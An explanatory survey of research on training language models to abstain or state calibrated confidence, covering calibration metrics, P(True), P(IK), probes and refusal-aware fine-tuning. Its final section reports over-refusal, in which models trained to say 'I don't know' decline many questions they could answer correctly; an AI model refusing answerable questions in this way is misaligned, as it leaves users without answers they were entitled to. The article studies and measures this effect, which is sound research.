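# Training language models to say when they do not know: abstention, stated confidence and internal knowledge

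## What a model can know about its own knowledge, and how to test its reports

Some of a large language model's answers are wrong, often in the same assured wording as the right ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, but they disagree on how broad the term is. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. One remedy is to train the model to admit uncertainty, either by declining to answer or by attaching a probability to its answer. Whether these admissions reduce errors and whether they reflect anything inside the model are separate questions that are easily confused.

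A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Always picking the most likely token gives much the same answer on every run, while picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, called sampling, can give a different answer each time.

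Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its computations, by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The models that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied at the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* were pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with the answers a company wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Often the scores come from an answer key, a set of known correct answers. If the scoring rule gives "I don't know" the same zero as an error, guessing never lowers the score.

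### Signals inside the model, reports in its words

Saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that its parameters hold information from which it can produce the right answer. An internal uncertainty signal is anything a researcher can compute from the model's workings that predicts whether its answer is right. Studies since 2022 have shown that such signals exist, and they come in three main kinds.

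Token probabilities are the signal of whether a model knows an answer that takes the least computation to get. One question in SimpleQA, a test made of difficult factual questions, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Token probabilities distinguish a model that puts 95% of its probability on one surname from a model that spreads it over a dozen. But probability also spreads over different wordings of the same answer. In an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), it is split between "10 cents" and "$0.10".

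Researchers can test whether a model knows a fact by asking it the same question ten times and grouping the answers by meaning. The model probably knows the fact if all ten answers agree, and is probably making them up if all ten differ. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found this agreement more informative than either a reading of the model's internals or its stated confidence, though measuring it takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

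A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a hidden state for every position in the text. Each hidden state is a vector, a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict some property from them alone, such as whether the model's answer will be right. The probe can make this prediction before the model has written any of the answer. To train a probe for correctness, the researcher needs the correct answers to the training questions.

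Users cannot see these internal signals, only the model's wording. That wording can express uncertainty through abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know") or through stated confidence, a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be correct. Next-token prediction does not guarantee that the wording agrees with the signals. In five small models from Qwen2.5, an older open family, Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and the probe's score.

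### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and attaches "70%" to every answer. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers that carry 70%, 70% should be right, and here they are. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

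ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

All ten answers fall into one group with no gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0, a perfect score. But a user can't tell from the "70%" which three answers are wrong.

This model lacks discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines AUROC as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The model gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, so all 21 pairs of its seven right and three wrong answers are ties, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and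 discrimination. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The model scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21.

Now let the same model say "90%" on the seven answers it gets right and "20%" on the three it gets wrong.

| | "70%" every time | "90%" when right, "20%" when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (0 is perfect) | 0 | 0.13 |
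| AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is perfect) | 0.21 | 0.019 |

Anyone deciding which answers to check would want the right-hand column, but ECE ranks it lower. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same warning about constant confidence, and real systems do drift towards it. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a method trained with little labelled data matched a better method on ECE but had a worse AUROC, apparently because its confidence stayed close to the model's average accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions and found that stated confidence had a better ECE than sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the recalibrated stated confidence never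 rose above 50%. A drop in ECE after training is therefore weak evidence that a model's reports follow its knowledge.

Abstention has the same weakness. If the model in the example declined five of its ten questions at random, its expected errors would fall from 3 to 1.5, but its expected right answers would also fall, from 7 to 3.5, and the answers it still gave would be no more reliable than before. A user wants selective abstention, in which the model declines mostly the questions it would have got wrong.

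### Two readings of the same improvement

Companies have commercial reasons to train models against confident errors, because a customer who catches an invented answer has less reason to pay for the next one. If this training makes the errors rarer, the model may have learned to report gaps in its knowledge whenever its internal signals show them, whatever the subject. Alternatively, training may have removed only the errors that an answer key can catch, by whatever route was easiest to learn. The model might hedge on every obscure name, state lower confidence in every answer, or recognize what a quiz question looks like, and any of these habits could raise its score.

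Both readings predict the same improvement on a test that resembles the training questions. But on questions that nobody has graded, only the first gives a reason to trust the model's reports about itself. Four tests help to distinguish the two readings.

### Four tests

Kadavath and colleagues worried that a model trained to predict its own success might learn only how hard questions are in general, and nothing about itself. One test is whether its reports separate its own right and wrong answers better than an outside judgement of difficulty would. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of other models that read the same question. On full test sets, the outside probes did about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of the factual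 questions, so a signal about one could stand in for a signal about another. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states had a small but consistent advantage in factual recall, about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, and no advantage in mathematics.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, after fine-tuning for the task, was better than Llama3-70B at predicting which of Llama3-70B's answers were right. So most of what can be predicted about a model's errors seems to be predictable from outside the model. A model's report that tracks only how difficult a question is may still be useful to a user, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge.

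A second test is whether a model's reports still work on topics and in formats that its training left out. Kadavath and colleagues found partial transfer between subjects, with poor calibration on the new ones. Transfer between formats can be weaker. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. They had set a rank correlation of 0.60 in advance as the threshold for a stable property, but the three pairs of formats had correlations of 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07.

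Under that scoring rule, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, so answering is the better choice whenever *p* is above two thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses but still passed in 27% of those cases, so the number and the choice can hardly both reflect the same estimate.

A third test is to change an internal signal while keeping the question the same. If the model's report depends on that signal, the report should change too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind on Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. From questions the model answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They then subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first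 group's. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden state on other questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This is good evidence that an internal confidence signal drives abstention.

If changing a signal inside a model changes its stated confidence, then the stated confidence depends on that signal, but the signal may not track the truth. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies components inside language models that produce high stated confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. Altering only ten of them greatly improved calibration. An intervention therefore supports the view that a model is reporting on its own knowledge only if the signal it changes predicts correctness.

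The hardest test is whether a model's report is still accurate when nobody can grade the answer, and there is little research on this. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 evaluated uncertainty against correctness. Only six used a test that needs no answer key, checking whether two uncertainty signals from the same model, such as its stated confidence and the agreement among its samples, match. A match is weaker evidence than accuracy, since both signals can be wrong together. Most probes don't solve the problem either, because they were trained using an answer key. Liang and colleagues suggest intervention as a check that needs no labels, which would make the causal test the main tool for ungraded questions.

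### Errors that raise no signal

Internal uncertainty signals mostly reflect a model's hesitation, and they are weak or absent when the model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact. Training the model to base its reports on those signals will leave many such errors uncorrected.

"Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in text. This association can lead a model to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which is correct, and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that errors of this type produce hidden states similar to those of recalled facts. In a Llama model, detectors separated these errors from facts with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without a strong association. After being trained to refuse,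 the model refused in 82% of the cases of unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones.

Probes can still detect some of the errors that a model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Sample agreement was useless for detecting them, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54, while probes trained and tested on the same set of questions reached 0.75 to 0.86. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but no fewer of these repeated ones.

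Encouraging abstention also changes which errors remain. Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited two models to say "I don't know". Among the questions the models answered wrongly, the share on which they stayed confidently wrong under every rephrasing fell from 36% to 4%. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confident errors. Detectors that use hidden states did better on such errors than detectors that rely on the model's words.

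## Training a model to predict whether it knows the answer

Much of the research on self-knowledge in language models builds on a July 2022 experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. They tested whether a model can judge an answer it has just given, and whether training can teach it to predict its success before it answers. They used four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, nearly always straight from pretraining. Researchers still use the two measures they introduced, P(True) and P(IK).

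### P(True): judging a proposed answer

P(True) is the probability a model gives to a specific answer being correct. Suppose a model answers "George Washington" when asked for the first US president. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, this proposed answer, and instructions to choose whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The method needs no extra training.

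Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), story passages with a missing last word (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and programming tasks. With no solved examples from the same task in the prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was badly calibrated. Adding twenty solved examples mostly fixed the calibration but did less to help P(True) separate right answers from wrong ones. On the short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. Larger models did better in almost every case.

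Current models do well on this measure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to write P(True) as a number for their answers to 99 trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.959 for Sonnet and 0.920 for DeepSeek, but these figures are rough because the models made only eight and nine errors. Switching to an equivalent prompt while keeping the answer fixed moved between 4% and 9% of the scores across a threshold of 0.8.

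A high AUROC for P(True) isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because whether an answer is true is a fact about the world. Anyone who knows who the first US president was can grade someone else's answer to that question. Kadavath and colleagues make this point, and their results support it. Larger models were better judges, and small models' answers were the easiest to judge for models of every size. The researchers designed P(IK) to get closer to a question about the model.

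### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model, separate from the one that predicts the next token, that gives this probability at the end of the question. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output.

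To make the labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question and marked them against the answer key. If 12 of the 30 are right, the true P(IK) is 0.4. The training data then holds 12 copies of the question marked "I know" and 18 marked "I don't know". When the new output gives the probability *p*, its total loss on these copies is

loss = −12 log *p* − 18 log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest at *p* = 12/30 = 0.4. The output therefore learns the share of right answers even though each single label is a yes or a no.

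P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer, does not quite measure knowledge. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could get a P(IK) of about 0.75 by picking numbers at random.

Kadavath and colleagues also considered training the model to write its confidence, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped this would allow examples in the prompt to help the model with new kinds of question, but they saw no major gain in early trials and continued with the added output. P(IK) is therefore a number that a researcher reads from that output, and it does not change what the model tells users. Later refusal training aimed to change the model's responses to users.

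On trivia questions held back from training, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The harder test was to train it on trivia alone and then apply it to other tasks. Kadavath and colleagues compared this with training on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming together:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
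|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia ranked questions in every other task better than chance, though only slightly better for story completion. Its calibration suffered much more than its ranking. On story completion, it gave nearly every passage a low P(IK), so its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering "50%" every time. It was underconfident on most new tasks. Training on four tasks corrected most of these problems on those four. On school mathematics, which neither version had trained on, the four-task version ranked questions better but was overconfident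 where the trivia version had been underconfident.

The model ranked arithmetic questions better than the trivia questions it was trained on, which makes arithmetic look like the most impressive case of transfer. But the arithmetic set runs from "4 plus 9" to 622 × 363 − 596, and the ranking may be better simply because the length of the numbers indicates much of the difficulty.

More surprisingly, P(IK) also responded to help in the prompt, although the model had been trained only on bare questions. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% to the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Across many trivia questions, short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones. On school mathematics, P(IK) generally rose as more of a worked hint was revealed. Hints that led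 to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than good hints did, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

This shows that the model has not just memorized which topics it does badly on, because P(IK) also changes with the information available to the model at the time. But another reader who saw the same article would also expect the model to succeed, so the result can't show that P(IK) draws on information that only the model has.

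### Putting confidence into words

Two months earlier, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had trained a model to write its confidence after its answer, which P(IK) does not do. They used the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 21 arithmetic tasks, split into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the format of the numbers.

Lin and colleagues used cruder labels than those for P(IK). They had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each sub-task and counted the correct answers. If GPT-3 got 61 right, they labelled all 100 answers "61%", including the wrong ones. They concede that 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low label, because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the label after the answer, using about 10,000 such examples, all from addition and subtraction.

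They tested it on two other sets of questions. One had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and the other had multiplication and division. GPT-3 was much better at questions with several right answers than at its training questions (median accuracy 65% against 21%), so it had to raise its confidence to be well calibrated. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

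| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's written confidence, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On questions with several right answers, the written confidence was clearly the best of the four methods, though still too low. On multiplication and division, it was no better than giving the same confidence every time, and both methods that use token probabilities beat it. The skill therefore transferred to one new kind of arithmetic and hardly at all to the other. Lin and colleagues did not test it outside arithmetic.

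To test what GPT-3 had learned, Lin and colleagues compared it with a simple statistical model that saw only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The simple model did worse on multiplication and division (0.177 against GPT-3's 0.127, where lower is better), but it was almost level on questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290). GPT-3's scores in this comparison differ from those in the main results, and using its main score of 0.220 on the second set would give it a larger lead there. Rules of thumb about digits and operations can't account for everything GPT-3 learned, but in this comparison they do almost as well on one of the two sets.

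The ordinary meaning of confidence words seems to have mattered little. In one version, GPT-3 stated its confidence using five words instead of percentages, and training it with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than training it with words from "lowest" to "highest".

Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally, and they argue that GPT-3 was reporting uncertainty it already had. Their best evidence is that 50 examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, worked almost as well as the full training set. Fifty examples are too few to teach a model to judge difficulty from scratch across so many sub-tasks, so this is a good argument that the relevant features came from pretraining. It doesn't establish what those features represent. Every question in a sub-task had the same label, so a model could fit the labels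 as well as possible by recognizing the sub-task and recalling how often GPT-3 succeeds at it, without being able to tell which of two similar sums GPT-3 had got wrong.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge

P(IK) has labels for individual questions, so it could in principle do better. But Kadavath and colleagues worried that it, too, might be measuring difficulty in general, so they compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. A's pretraining went through a high-quality collection of text four times, while B's went through it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict its own success on trivia.

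The informative questions are those on which the two models differed: 650 that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did.

| Average P(IK) | Only A correct | Only B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores on average to the questions that only it got right than to those that only the other model got right. If both had been estimating the same general difficulty, they would have agreed on which group was easier. The difference was small, however, at 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B, and each model's average score was below 50% even on the questions that only it got right.

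This comparison also has a gap, because each model learned from its own record. A model could learn from graded examples that it does badly on questions about opera, for instance, without any access to its internal state, and another model could learn the same thing from the same examples. In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained both models to predict A's results, and then both to predict B's. If a model has private access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own results better than the other model does. The two models were almost equally good at predicting A's results (AUROC 0.8633 starting from A, 0.8631 starting from B), but B was better at predicting its own (0.8717 against 0.8460). They called these results mixed but encouraging, though "mixed" seems the fairer word, since only B had a clear advantage in predicting itself.

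### Later tests against outside predictors

Later tests have mostly gone against private self-knowledge about correctness, apart from a small advantage in recalling facts.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families to estimate whether a given answer was correct. This is in effect a trained version of P(True). Training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. With their best method, the estimates remained reliable when the format changed between multiple choice and open questions.

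To see how much of this performance came from recognizing hard topics, they kept the labels but replaced the model's answers with other incorrect answers, so that only the question could help predict the label. Training on this data gave clearly worse estimates than training on the real answers, but they were still about as good as a probe's. So the question alone accounts for a good part of the performance, and judging the answer adds to it.

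Kapoor and colleagues then tested whether one model could predict which of another model's answers were right. Mistral 7B did this better for Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B itself did. In another test, classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent the meaning of a text, were competitive with probes on each model's own hidden states. The researchers concluded that these uncertainty estimates are probably not specific to the model.

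A predictor that sees the answer can do better by knowing more about the subject, which might mask a weaker model's private knowledge of its own correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* addresses this by hiding the answer, which turns the task into P(IK). Qwen2.5-72B's earlier lead over Llama3-70B then disappeared. The two were about equally good at predicting either model's success, so neither had an advantage in predicting its own.

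The same work found that other models' graded answers help a model predict correctness, though self-knowledge does not. A small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to predict whether a target model's answers were correct, using graded answers either from that model alone or from eight models together. Pooling raised its AUROC from 0.857 to 0.890 on Llama3.1-8B's answers and from 0.811 to 0.865 on Gemma3-27B's. The pooled data had eight times as many examples, which must explain some of the gain, but examples of other models' mistakes could hardly have helped if the models' mistakes had nothing in common.

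Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found a similar result with a different task. They gave six models dictionary-style definitions and asked for the word. The best predictor of a model's failure on a word was the average failure rate of the other five models, which predicted failure better than any probe on the model's own hidden states. The models' own ratings of whether they would recognize the word had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.59 for predicting whether they could produce it.

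All these comparisons include the many questions on which models agree, and including them can hide a private signal. Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions on which models disagreed, as Kadavath and colleagues had done with models A and B. The small advantage they found for factual recall also appeared in a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, on two of three factual datasets. The difference in AUROC was 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA.

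The advantage is more believable because of where it appears in the network. It is absent in the early layers, becomes reliable roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through, and then grows. Ashuach and colleagues read this as a sign that the model is retrieving facts from memory. Two models may have learned different facts in pretraining, and only the model's own internal states contain the result of its retrieval. In mathematics, any model can mostly judge a problem's difficulty from its text, which would explain why they found no such advantage at any depth.

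Researchers also disagree about whether models can predict their own behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which fine-tuned models predicted properties of their own outputs better than other models could. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), critics replied that models predict similar models well and that a model is most similar to itself.

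Newer results are mixed on whether models have an advantage in predicting or explaining their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models estimated the distribution of their own outputs better than other models did, without any fine-tuning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that gave the same answer. But in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their measured behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the same record to predict them better (correlation 0.28) than they predicted themselves (0.19). Even clear evidence of better self-prediction would reveal little about P(IK), because a model can predict exactly what it will answer without being able to tell whether the answer is true.

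*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) is the most direct test of what a model gains from training on its own record of accuracy. Kim and Moon fine-tuned three models that take images as well as text to predict their own accuracy on kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had asked about single questions. They then tested the models on kinds of task left out of training. As a control, they trained each model in the same way to predict a different model's accuracy.

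Before training, the three models overestimated their accuracy on the new tasks by 13 to 16 points. After training on their own record, they were off by 2.3 points or less. When they were trained on another model's record instead, their predictions moved towards that model's accuracy and ended 7 to 9 points off. So training on their own record did teach the models how accurate they are overall.

This training did not teach the models where they are weak. When asked which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on, the trained models chose correctly in 48% to 68% of cases, where chance is 50%. Picking the kind of task on which other models had the higher average accuracy was correct in 94% to 96% of cases. Training on a model's own record was not reliably better at revealing its particular weaknesses than training on another model's record.

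Yet the models do contain information about those weaknesses. Kim and Moon had 26 open models answer five questions of each kind and, without grading the answers, averaged the probability each model gave to its own answers. They then removed from both this average and the model's accuracy whatever the other models' accuracy could predict, and correlated the remainders. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for what the models had predicted in words beforehand and 0.13 for the confidence they stated right after answering. With other models' answer probabilities, it was −0.01, so the signal is specific to each model.

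The gap was wider in two of OpenAI's commercial models. With all the questions of each kind included, GPT-6 Luna's answer probabilities had a correlation of 0.78, compared with −0.03 for its predictions in words. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.45.

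## Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know"

A model's answer probabilities can contain information about its errors that is missing from its written answers. To make the answers reflect this information, a company can fine-tune the model on examples in which the right response is "I don't know". The questions that should get that response differ from one model to the next.

### Why training answers must fit the model

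John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point in a 2023 talk that the technology site The Decoder summarized. He pictured a pretrained model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model a function that looks up facts in the store and writes them out.

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". If the model already stores this fact, training on the example teaches it to retrieve stored facts and output them. If the fact is missing, the example teaches it to make up a plausible answer, even though the answer in the data is true.

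The people who write training answers can't see what a model knows, so some of their answers will be of the harmful kind. Training on another model's answers has the same problem. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would invent facts more often, because they know fewer of the facts in it. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that a model trained this way might also learn to decline questions it could answer, if ChatGPT had declined them.

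*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, generalizes the argument. People often act on information that a model trained to imitate them never sees. The model learns to guess that information and then act as confidently as if it had seen it.

Readers who commented on Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's parameters, so the model may store the new fact. Goldberg had already addressed this in the essay, arguing that memorizing one answer does little harm, but that fine-tuning is meant to teach a habit that carries over to other questions, and here the habit is making things up. The second was that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models fine-tuned only on written answers hallucinated less than models that also had reinforcement learning, the reverse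 of what Schulman's argument suggests.

A later experiment isolates the effect better. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 trivia questions, about a quarter of which it probably did not know the answers to. They then tested it on 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. After training on the correct answer to every question, its accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%. When they instead trained it to refuse the unknown questions, accuracy was 95.9%, counting correct answers that came with an apology. Both runs used the same questions, so teaching the model answers it did not know probably caused most of the drop in the first run.

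*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) also supports the argument. It reports that a model answers unfamiliar questions in the same way that its fine-tuning examples answered questions unfamiliar to the model. If so, changing the answers in those few examples should change how the model responds to other unfamiliar questions.

### The standard recipe

Refusal-aware fine-tuning puts this idea into practice in four steps:

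1. Sample one or more answers from the model to each training question.
2. Grade the answers against an answer key.
3. Where the model fails, make a refusal the target. Elsewhere, keep a correct answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs of questions and targets.

Sampling and grading also produced the labels for P(IK), but here the model learns to put the verdict into words.

Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from the model. In their simplest version, they counted a question as known if at least one of the ten was right, and trained the model to give one of its own correct answers. Otherwise they trained it to reply, "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question."

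That rule treats a question the model gets right once in ten tries like one it always gets right. Another version therefore kept all ten samples as separate training examples and replaced only the wrong ones with refusals. If the model was right nine times out of ten, the training examples for that question were nine correct answers and one refusal. A third version put the share of correct samples into the target response, as in "I'm about 90% confident".

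*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) needed only one sampled answer per question. In its main method, the training target is always the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not. This still trains the model to write answers it does not know, which Schulman warned against, though users can discount the answers labelled "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

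Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer, because they contradict common sense or mention made-up concepts. Models trained with R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of them, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. R-Tuning helped less consistently on ordinary questions from subjects left out of training. There, they measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On one dataset, R-Tuning raised average precision from 64.1 to 77.3 for a 13-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 78.1 to 74.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

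Meta published a commercial version of the recipe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's stated principle was that post-training should align the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. To avoid hiring people to write an answer key, Meta's researchers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. They sampled Llama 3's answers and had it grade them for correctness, using the passage as a reference, and for informativeness. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training target.

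The questions come from pretraining data, so a wrong answer shows that the model failed to retain or retrieve a fact it was trained on. But the model grades its own answers, and the method can only find errors that the passage contradicts. Meta gave no separate results for this step, so its contribution to Llama 3's accuracy is unknown.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Nearly every version of the method causes over-refusal, meaning that the trained model also declines questions it used to get right. Yang and colleagues measured both the intended effect and over-refusal on trivia questions like those used in training and on a separate set drawn from people's search queries.

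| Method | Errors turned into refusals, trivia | Right answers turned into refusals, trivia | Errors turned into refusals, search queries | Right answers turned into refusals, search queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits "I don't know", no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| One target per question | 47.7% | 9.9% | 31.0% | 9.8% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 51.1% | 13.6% |
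| All ten samples as targets | 67.7% | 15.9% | 64.7% | 24.4% |

Every method makes the model refuse a much larger share of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right. But the percentages understate how many right answers are lost, because the original model got 74% of the trivia questions right. Refusing 15.9% of those comes to about 12% of all questions, compared with at most 18% for the refused errors. So about two in five of that model's refusals were on questions it could have answered.

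The version that caught the most errors was also the one whose caution generalized worst. On new material, it refused nearly a quarter of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) likewise found that fine-tuning for honesty often generalized poorly, and used reinforcement learning instead.

One possible cause is that the training labels are unreliable near the boundary between "known" and "unknown" questions. A lucky guess puts a question in the "known" group, and a correct answer in an unexpected format can put one in the "unknown" group. Two questions about which the model is equally unsure may then have opposite training targets.

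An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, tried to remove such questions. They trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states for 10,000 trivia questions to separate those it answered correctly from those it did not. The probe separates the two groups with a flat boundary, and a question's distance from the boundary indicates how clearly it belongs to one group. Among the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not far above chance. They therefore fine-tuned the model only on the quarter of the remaining questions farthest from it.

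The main score combines how well a model answers the questions it knows with how well it declines those it doesn't. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, it was 77.6 after training on the farthest quarter, 74.6 on a middle quarter and 73.2 on the nearest. Training on unfiltered data in the style of R-Tuning scored 75.0. Much of the gain is available without a probe. Training only on questions that the model got either right all ten times or wrong all ten times scored 76.2.

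The filter also reduced correct answers. An and colleagues gave a model passages that contained the answers to its questions. The original model answered 71.2% correctly and 28.8% incorrectly. After training on the filtered data, its errors fell to 9.2%, but its correct answers fell to between 51.5% and 55.8%, depending on where the probe read the hidden state.

Whether the filter is worth using also depends on that choice. With a probe that read the end of the question, training on unfiltered data resulted in 67.3% correct answers and 13.0% wrong ones. The filter reduced correct answers by 15.8 points and errors by 3.8 points, which benefits only a user for whom an error does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. With a probe that read the end of the model's answer, the filter slightly increased correct answers and slightly reduced errors.

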